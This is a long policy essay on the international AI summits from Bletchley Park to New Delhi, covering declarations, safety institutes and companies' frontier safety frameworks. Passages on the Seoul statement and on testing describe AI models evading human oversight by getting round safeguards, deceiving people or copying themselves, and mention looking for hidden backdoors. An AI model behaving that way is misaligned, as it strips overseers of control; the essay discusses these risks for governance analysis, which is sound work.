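Critics objected to the topics the organisers had left out and the people they had not invited. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak. They included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. The TUC, Britain's trade union confederation, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories wrote about harms "felt in the here and now", such as algorithms dismissing employees, lenders judging applicants by postcode, and police relying on discredited software to predict crime.

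Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, complained that AI was already influencing who got hired and fired while working people were not represented in the discussion. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group argued that British public bodies were exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions, and that the government was letting the companies that profit from AI set its agenda. Company heads had helped propose the summit, which gives Burke's second complaint some support but does not show that they were wrong about the risks.

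Others criticized the term "frontier". In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls it a moving target that exempts existing models from governance. This was a fair criticism of the definition that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had adopted for their industry group in July 2023, which covered only models that exceed the best existing ones. Britain's definition was better because it also covered models that match the best existing ones, including the most advanced products already on sale. It still excluded the simpler systems that banks, employers and police forces were using.

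Criticism also came from an invited government. On the summit's opening day, US vice-president Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London, published as *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity, but asked whether it was not also "existential" for an old man to lose his health insurance through a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of a biased facial recognition match. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

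The organisers replied that other processes were already dealing with bias, misinformation and jobs, so a summit on frontier risks would add to this work without repeating it. They also said that a useful discussion had to be small. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, attributed the limit of 100 guests to the size of the venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. To hear from more people, the government held four events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK.

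The reply that other processes were handling these harms was reasonable for international work, where the Council of Europe, for example, was already negotiating its convention on AI. It was much weaker for domestic policy. The government had said it was addressing the harms through its own white paper, but the paper would have done nothing for a worker dismissed by an algorithm. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, responded that it "makes no regulatory changes".

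A small venue limits how many people can attend, but the host still chooses who they are, so the reply about numbers does not answer the objection about the guest list. Most of the civil society organisations that had come to London for the summit met separately at the British Library, as CSIS reports, while the heads of AI companies took part in the session on testing. About 150 representatives eventually attended, including some from civil society, so the organisers had some room to exceed their original limit.

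### Seoul: three goals, with more detail on safety

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and dropped "safety" from its name. It produced three texts, which the Australian government republished together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Innovation meant investment, skills, public services and access to AI resources for small firms and universities. Inclusivity meant sharing the benefits, teaching people to use AI and helping developing countries build capacity.

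Judged by its headings, safety had fallen from the summit's only theme to one of three. Yet ministers now described dangerous capabilities that governments had left vague at Bletchley Park. The safety chapter of the Ministerial Statement has six paragraphs:

- **1.1, all risks.** Ministers want to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", from both current and frontier systems. The principles they name include transparency, privacy, accountability, human oversight and effective data protection.
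- **1.2, the role of governments.** Governments should set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries and promote credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. Together with companies, researchers and civil society, they should identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe without suitable safeguards.
- **1.3, weapons.** One severe risk is a model that gives non-state actors meaningful help in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
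- **1.4, escape from oversight.** Another is a model that evades human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.
- **1.5, developers.** Developers have a particular responsibility for the safety of their systems, and governments should keep a constructive dialogue with them.
- **1.6, institutes.** AI safety institutes and similar bodies should share good practice and test data, and work together on guidelines for testing. Their methods should take account of different languages and cultures.

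Paragraph 1.1 addresses part of the criticism of Bletchley Park in almost the same words Harris had used, but the next three paragraphs, which contain the detailed work, still concern severe risks from frontier models. Paragraph 1.4 is the larger advance because the governments in Seoul specified behaviour that testers could try to provoke in a laboratory, for instance by giving a model access to a server and watching whether it tries to copy itself. At Bletchley Park, governments had written only of "unintended issues of control", which could mean almost any malfunction.

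A severe-risk threshold is the point at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. Suppose testers find that a model can guide someone with a basic science degree through making a pathogen. If governments have set the threshold there, the developer must add safeguards that work or withhold the model. Besides capabilities, the ministers listed a model's limitations and tendencies, the strength of its safeguards, its likely uses, and the wider system around it as possible factors. For example, a model that is harmless behind a well-guarded service can be dangerous if anyone can download and alter it.

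China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but signed neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement. The leaders who agreed on the Seoul Declaration represented the same ten countries, plus the EU, that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley Park, so China was already outside that group. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement was a change in position, because that statement is the closer counterpart of the Bletchley Declaration. Of the countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign the statement, and Ireland belongs to the EU, which did. Mexico and New Zealand signed the statement but had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

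The UK government noted in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that Chinese officials, academics and companies came to Seoul in person and joined the ministers' discussion of safety. But getting more exact language meant going without China's agreement.

### The safety institutes and their network

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, the first such government body, at Bletchley Park and told it to be ready to test the models due for release in 2024. Harris announced an American institute in her London speech. The British institute received far more public money than its American and European counterparts, and its remit, from bias and misinformation to loss of control, was wider than the summit's. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was surprised that a public body could run large tests as soon as his company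 gave it access to a model. The institute could test a model before release only if the developer gave it such access.

In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, leaders suggested that such institutes could exchange information about what models can do, monitor harms and safety incidents, build tests and datasets jointly, and share technical resources. The leaders also wanted the institutes' methods to be compatible. Otherwise, one institute might find a model safe and another find it dangerous merely because they had tested for different things. The annex ends with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network among key partners.

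This was the founding text of the network of AI safety institutes. It provided no budget or secretariat, and no right to demand a model from a company. Because no treaty was needed, governments with institutes could start cooperating quickly, but any of them could also easily change its institute's purpose. Several have since renamed theirs. The institutes were still the most durable product of the two summits, because their staff kept testing models after the meetings ended, which the declarations alone could not ensure.

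### What the companies promised

On the first day in Seoul, 16 companies and research organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, accepted these commitments on severe risks even though China's government signed neither Seoul text. Four more companies joined later.

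The main promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database entry with an unofficial copy, each company would take these steps:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them.
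3. Describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this.
6. Give people inside the company clear responsibility and enough resources.
7. Publish how it was carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.
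8. Explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in the process.

The fourth promise is unusually strong for a voluntary text, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a product it had spent heavily on. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. It could consult its government and outside testers "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep the promise honestly and still release a model that its competitors would have held back.

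METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their own before the Seoul summit. The commitments extended the practice to the other signatories, which had nine months to publish their policies.

### What the trackers found

Many companies missed the deadline or met it only in part. Shortly after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded in a press release on its tracker that most of the 16, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had left at least one component of the promise unfulfilled. The test was demanding, since a company with a serious framework could fail over one missing component.

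By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories, and Magic and Nvidia had joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

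*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories are among the eight that failed to publish. But the eight also include companies from Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and the United States.

A company can publish a framework and leave out the hardest parts. METR compared the contents of the 12 policies, and its results show how many signatories put the central promises in writing:

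| What the signatory had done by December 2025 | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published a frontier safety policy | 12 |
| Included capability thresholds | 9 |
| Included conditions for halting release plans | 9 |
| Included conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Included all three of these elements | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The count may be slightly too low, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on something other than capabilities, such as an estimate of risk. It may also be too high, because METR recorded whether an element was present and did not grade its quality.

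In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI graded the 12 policies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices in the 12 documents would have scored 54%. The benchmark is severe for such a young industry, and the researchers judged what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. The 54% is therefore more informative than the 18%, because most companies had committed to much less than their competitors had shown to be possible.

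Some of the weakest parts were those that governments had cared about most in Seoul. Companies offered few worked-out safeguards against loss of control and mostly described research they hoped to do. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and many reserved the right to decide later whether to pause. Several measured a model's risk against what competitors had already released, so if one company lowers its standard, the others can follow without breaking their own rules.

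Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. This was inconsistent with the Seoul text, in which the signatories expected their approaches to change but promised to explain publicly how and why.

No government could punish a company for breaking the Seoul commitments, but lawmakers have since written rules that rely on the same kind of document, a company's own safety framework. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates it. Vague wording can now protect companies legally, since a court would struggle to find that a developer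 broke a promise to "consider" a pause.

### The thresholds governments meant to share

Governments had set themselves a similar deadline. At the end of the Ministerial Statement, they planned to identify thresholds for severe risks with companies, researchers and civil society, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition" of developing proposals for consideration before the Paris summit. Britain's press release put this more firmly, calling it an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds for the first time.

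It is unclear whether governments completed these proposals in time. The ministers named no lead country or drafting body, and they did not promise to publish the result. Their ambition to have proposals ready for discussion was also easy to meet, because a private exchange of drafts between officials would be enough.

At the end of 2025, companies still set their own thresholds, and these differed. For biological weapons, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them. OpenAI compared what a novice could do with the model to what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looked for additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore carefully test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

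Any proposals that governments agreed on before Paris had not become a common standard by then. The European code of practice requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, and the Californian law requires them to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but both leave much of the choice to the developer.

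## 2025: Paris turns to action and investment

### How France recast the summit

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli explains that "action" in practice meant getting more people and organisations to use AI. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism, and the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries.

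The meeting was also much larger than the one at Bletchley Park. British officials had planned for 100 guests, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, including several dozen heads of state. Around 100 side events took place over about ten days. Caroli thinks the meeting's size made consensus much harder but helped France attract interest and investment in its own AI industry.

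The organisers prepared the summit in five workstreams. Public interest AI dealt with shared data, tools and computing power for projects that serve the public. The future of work covered jobs and training, and innovation and culture covered both investment and AI's effects on creative work. The group on global governance tried to map the many rules and institutions already dealing with AI. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reports that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations took part over seven months. They looked at technical standards, safety frameworks and ethics guidelines, among other things. The fifth workstream, trust in AI, included misuse and loss of control, which had filled the programme at Bletchley Park.

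The largest announcements were about investment. Macron said that investors had committed €109 billion to AI in France over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, then announced €200 billion for Europe. Most of the European sum was not public money, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, describes it as an investment fund in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. According to CSIS, more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission's InvestAI initiative was to add €50 billion.

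These were promises of future spending, and none depended on what governments agreed at the summit. They are good evidence of what France and the EU wanted from it, but not of what the other participants wanted. France also launched Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI, with $400 million, less than 0.5% of the sum Macron had announced for the French AI industry.

### The Paris Statement

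On 11 February governments issued the AI Action Summit's outcome document, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). A note at the top limits it to civil uses of AI, the same limit that applied at the earlier summits. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all EU national delegations had voted to endorse the Statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

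The published list of signatories has 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. They named six main priorities, and the AI Action Summit (2025) attached very different amounts of follow-up to each:

| Priority, in the order of the Statement | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Make AI accessible, to reduce digital divides | A platform and incubator for public interest AI |
| Ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | Further work on information integrity and transparency |
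| Help innovation thrive and avoid market concentration | None specified |
| Encourage uses of AI that benefit work and labour markets | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs |
| Make AI sustainable for people and the planet | An observatory on AI's energy impact, with the International Energy Agency |
| Strengthen international cooperation on governance | Support for two planned UN bodies |

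"Safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives in the Statement's second priority. Such a list commits governments to little, because the qualities can conflict. For instance, the signatories favoured open models elsewhere but did not explain what should happen when people can download such a model and remove its safeguards.

Energy, jobs and market concentration were the main new subjects. The signatories noted that they had discussed energy "at a Summit for the first time". The subject suited the host, because data centres need a great deal of electricity and Macron used his speech to advertise France's nuclear power stations. Market concentration, in which a few companies control most of an industry, received only a brief phrase in the third priority, with no measure to reduce it.

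A short paragraph near the end covers safety. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. The only risks they promised in the paragraph to keep addressing were those AI poses to information integrity, such as disinformation. British officials had tried to leave these risks to other forums in 2023.

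The Statement uses the word "safety" four times, including once in the name of the Bletchley Park summit, so CSIS exaggerates when it concludes that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the Statement lacks the detail that ministers had given in Seoul, where they described models that help make biological weapons or escape human oversight. It mentions neither danger, nor the severe-risk thresholds that the ministers had hoped to have ready by then.

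Much of the vocabulary of the ethics period is also missing. The signatories asked for AI that is ethical and based on human rights, and acknowledged UNESCO's Recommendation, but the words "bias", "discrimination", "accountability", "privacy" and "data protection" do not appear. All of these concerns except discrimination were in the Bletchley Declaration, which critics had attacked for neglecting present harms.

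### Two refusals for different reasons

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. CSIS reports that a British government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the Statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The second complaint fits the content of the Paris text, which does not cover cyberattacks or biotechnology. The limit to civil uses does not explain it, because Britain had hosted Bletchley Park on the same terms and still obtained language on both subjects.

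The American reasons are harder to establish, because the best accounts of them are second-hand. CSIS writes that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's article for RUSI, The Times reported during the summit that Washington had insisted on a text without existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final Statement omits existential risk, but its signatories refer several times to the UN and promise to promote an international discussion on AI and the environment. It is unclear whether American pressure kept existential risk out, since the French organisers had shown little interest in including it.

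Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February is the most direct evidence of the administration's thinking. He told the other leaders that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He thought conferences on new technology were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, in The Spectator, also quotes his prediction that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

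According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), Vance set out four aims for the administration:

1. Keep American AI technology the global gold standard.
2. Avoid excessive regulation.
3. Remove ideological bias from AI.
4. Make AI-driven growth good for workers.

Vance supported the second aim with an argument about competition. When a dominant company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. A large developer can pay for lawyers and testing that a small rival cannot afford, so it may gain from rules that look like a burden. He also said that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, discouraged small companies from offering their products in Europe.

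This is a good reason to examine whom a rule would shut out, but a regulation that favours a large company can still prevent a disaster. The argument also does not explain the refusal to sign, because the Paris Statement contained no safety regulation.

Vance objected to a safety agenda that might slow American companies, but he treated hostile states as a serious threat. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* transcribes a passage in which he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces, watch people and capture foreign data. He promised that the administration would block such efforts.

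Britain asked for more on security and a clearer plan for global governance, while the United States apparently wanted less about the UN, diversity and the environment. France could have added a stronger paragraph on cyberattacks without necessarily losing American support, but a more precise plan for global governance would probably have made the United States even less likely to sign.

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign the Paris statement. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed it, including China, which had joined neither of the Seoul texts. Besides Britain and the United States, the countries missing from the list of signatories are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, though their absence alone does not establish that they refused.

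### Whether Paris abandoned safety or corrected a narrow agenda

In his article for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that France broke off a process the world still needed. He credits the Bletchley Park summit with three ambitions: a more rigorous science of frontier risks, a place for companies to present and improve their safety frameworks, and cooperation between governments on cross-border dangers. Like the British organisers in 2023, he thought other forums already covered the wider social questions. In his view, France therefore duplicated their work and gave up the one meeting of leaders that concentrated on extreme risks.

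He thought the timing especially bad because the heads of leading AI companies were predicting that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, would arrive within years. If they were right, governments had little time to agree on safeguards. He did not treat the predictions as proven, but he thought it reckless to ignore them.

Others worried about frontier AI reacted similarly. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

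Supporters of the new agenda thought the earlier summits had spent too much time on speculative risks. Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, made this case in an analysis republished by the trade partnership eTrade for all. Diplo praised the summit for turning to jobs, the economy and the public good, and argued that AI should serve society's needs before those of companies. The French organisers took a similar view. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls the opening speaker telling delegates that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction.

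The United Nations secretary-general also raised the issue of fairness between countries, warning in published remarks that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations were being left "out in the cold". A summit about the next generation of American models might seem remote to a country with few computers and no AI company, while cheaper access to AI could help its hospitals and schools within a few years.

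The dispute turns partly on what governments would do with a broader agenda. Measured against Ó hÉigeartaigh's three ambitions, Paris did badly:

- **Science.** The first International AI Safety Report came out shortly before the summit, but the organisers moved its discussion to a back room.
- **Company frameworks.** Participating organisations arranged presentations in hotels around Paris. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework at the official event, where they preferred to show new products.
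- **Cooperation between governments.** The signatories thanked the earlier summits but added no measure against severe risks, and two of the countries best equipped to test frontier models stayed out.

The claim that Paris corrected the neglect of present harms has only slightly more support. The observatories may produce useful research on jobs, but they give no new rights to workers dismissed by an algorithm. Diplo considered the call to avoid market concentration strong, although the signatories set out no action to achieve it. Consumer protection and intellectual property appear only in a list of subjects for "global reflection". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted a summit on extreme risks, observed that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" too.

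The Paris summit did make a correction on access, as the signatories made reducing digital divides their first priority and backed it with an institution and some money. Otherwise, the evidence fits the charge of abandonment better, because the summit replaced a specific programme on severe risks with mostly general language on a wider range of subjects. France and the EU gained investment, which neither side in this dispute had put first.

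The agreement among 58 states gave many of them little to implement, though supporters could still argue that agreement among so many was worth some loss of detail. CSIS reports that some European officials were so disappointed by the lack of tangible results that they considered asking for an end to the summits, leaving the work to UN processes and the Global Partnership on AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards the goals of Bletchley Park, since a meeting on every AI problem at once would produce weak results on all of them. He proposed a separate channel for safety and security, focused narrowly on the most advanced models. It would need close contact with technical and security experts, and the United States might accept it because it would not require broad regulation. He expected the British and American institutes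 to do much of the work. Britain had already renamed its institute, and the United States renamed its own soon afterwards.

### From safety to security in Britain

On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. "Security" here means protection against serious threats to the country and its citizens, which is much broader than data security. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out the changes:

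- **Kept.** The institute would continue to study how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.
- **Added.** A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.
- **Dropped.** The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Its tests on frontier models had largely focused on security, but bias had been within its original remit, so excluding it narrowed what the institute could do. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination.

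Under its new name, the institute still worked on loss of control, the possibility that a model itself could act dangerously, as well as on threats from criminals and hostile states. The press release had left this unclear, but in the letter Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not afford to ignore them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed.

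The AI Now Institute objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a move towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the technology's own cyber vulnerabilities could create new threats. Kyle described a more limited purpose, to assess whether advanced models could help with science that has both civilian and military uses. Both accounts could be true, because a government can study a model's dangers and later decide to use it.

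MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government abolished Kyle's former department and transferred AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. A UK government fact sheet places the AI Security Institute there too, alongside AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. The institute's stated mission still focuses on the risks of advanced AI. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of those risks and to develop and test ways to reduce them.

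### From safety to standards in the United States

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

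Even so, the US Department of Commerce kept much of the technical work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, help write guidelines, and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would stay within NIST, the government's standards agency.

The department added tasks about competition with other countries. The centre would assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and monitor the international AI race. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international standards.

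The announcement does not name loss of control among the risks, though it does not list any abandoned tasks either. The word "demonstrable" could make that omission matter, because testers can already show that a model helps with a cyberattack, while the danger that a future model might escape control is harder to demonstrate in advance. The centre was to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, though an American model could also behave this way.

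Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a statement that treated the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. The centre's list of tasks suggests continuity in testing but a change in purpose. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) similarly predicted more attention to commercial AI's potential and continued evaluation of its safety. Because the centre both tests American models for danger and defends American companies against foreign rules, it has a reason to be cautious about publishing bad results.

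*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump ordered officials in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". The centre then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on NIST's web page of the same name begins with the same wording as in 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

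According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had no permanent director. One had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared political pressure could weaken the centre's findings, while others hoped closer contact with the president would bring it more money.

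The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had asked in August why the centre's AI safety reports had stopped. NIST is still taking comments, until 22 February 2027, on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone with a task. Such guidance can improve other people's tests, but the public cannot learn from it how a particular model performed.

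### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had proposed in Seoul, began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) commits the members to work together in four areas: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It describes the members' institutes as bodies that suggest solutions to risks "in order to minimize harm".

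After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. All ten members, including the United States, stayed and continued their work on testing methods, and Britain took on a new role as coordinator. The announcement does not formally end any of the four original areas, but it concentrates on measurement and presents public trust as a means to wider adoption of AI.

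This shift affects how members think about their tests. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that evaluators should set clear objectives, explain their methods, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They leave open whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", which explains how the quality being tested could lead to real harm.

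Suppose two laboratories test the same model's knowledge of chemistry. One gives it an exam and reports a score. The other identifies the step in making a weapon that stops most amateurs, then tests whether the model helps them past it. The exam is easier to repeat and to compare between countries, but a government can learn much about the danger only from the second test. A network that exists to prevent harm therefore has a stronger reason to ask for the second test than a measurement network, which can treat both as good science.

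The members have continued their technical work under the new name. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, they presented their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, comparing results and drawing out a model's full abilities. The Canadian and Singaporean members still call themselves AI safety institutes (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network plans to work next on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with less human direction than a chatbot.

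## February 2026: New Delhi organises the summit around impact

### Three sutras and seven chakras

India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first held in the Global South and by far the largest. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000, while *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, puts it at about 600,000. About 150 representatives attended the first summit, at Bletchley Park. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, described the open admission as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers on AI.

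The organisers built the programme on three "sutras": people, planet and progress. In *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA explains that a sutra is a short saying that condenses wisdom into a guide for life. The next level of the programme had seven "chakras", named after the body's energy centres in ancient Indian philosophy. Each chakra had a working group with an Indian chair and co-chairs from one or two other countries, and each contributed at least one voluntary initiative to the summit's declaration.

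| Working group | Co-chairs besides India | Initiative in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Philippines, Rwanda | Guiding principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Switzerland, Nigeria | A platform for exchanging knowledge about adopting AI |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Brazil, Japan | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
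| Science | Canada, Singapore | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | France | Guiding principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure |
| Democratising AI Resources | Egypt, Kenya | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Netherlands, Indonesia | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for spreading successful uses |

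Safety was the whole subject at Bletchley Park in 2023, but in New Delhi only one of seven groups dealt with it. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group, which met in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on Sunil Abraham's website. The group's main aim was to give every country the means to check AI systems. MP-IDSA mentions tests for bias, automated audits, watermarks for AI-generated content, and adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Such tools can check a lending model for bias at least as well as they can check whether a model might help someone make a pathogen, so the group's remit was wider than the two kinds of risk Britain had chosen for Bletchley Park.

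A week before the summit, the group planned two products, a "trusted AI commons" and a "global governance framework for AI", according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. Only the commons appears in the declaration. It comes with a "voluntary guidance note", but it is unclear whether the note is what remained of the framework.

### India's case for putting impact first

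Indian officials focused first on people AI had not yet reached. Before the summit, the government's Press Information Bureau described AI as a national tool for "access, inclusion, and equity at scale". A year earlier in Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had argued that governance should encourage innovation and the use of AI for the global good as well as manage risk.

On this view, a developing country can lose more from having no AI than from having imperfect AI. Software that sometimes misreads X-rays may still save lives in a rural clinic without a radiologist, though it might add little in a well-staffed city hospital. The obstacles to using AI are the price of computing power, unreliable electricity, a shortage of trained staff, and language. MP-IDSA notes that people speak more than 7,100 languages and that AI works well in only a few of them. Earlier summits had dealt with how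 to govern frontier models safely, but Singh and colleagues add that rules drawn up mainly with the leading developers could also entrench those developers' power.

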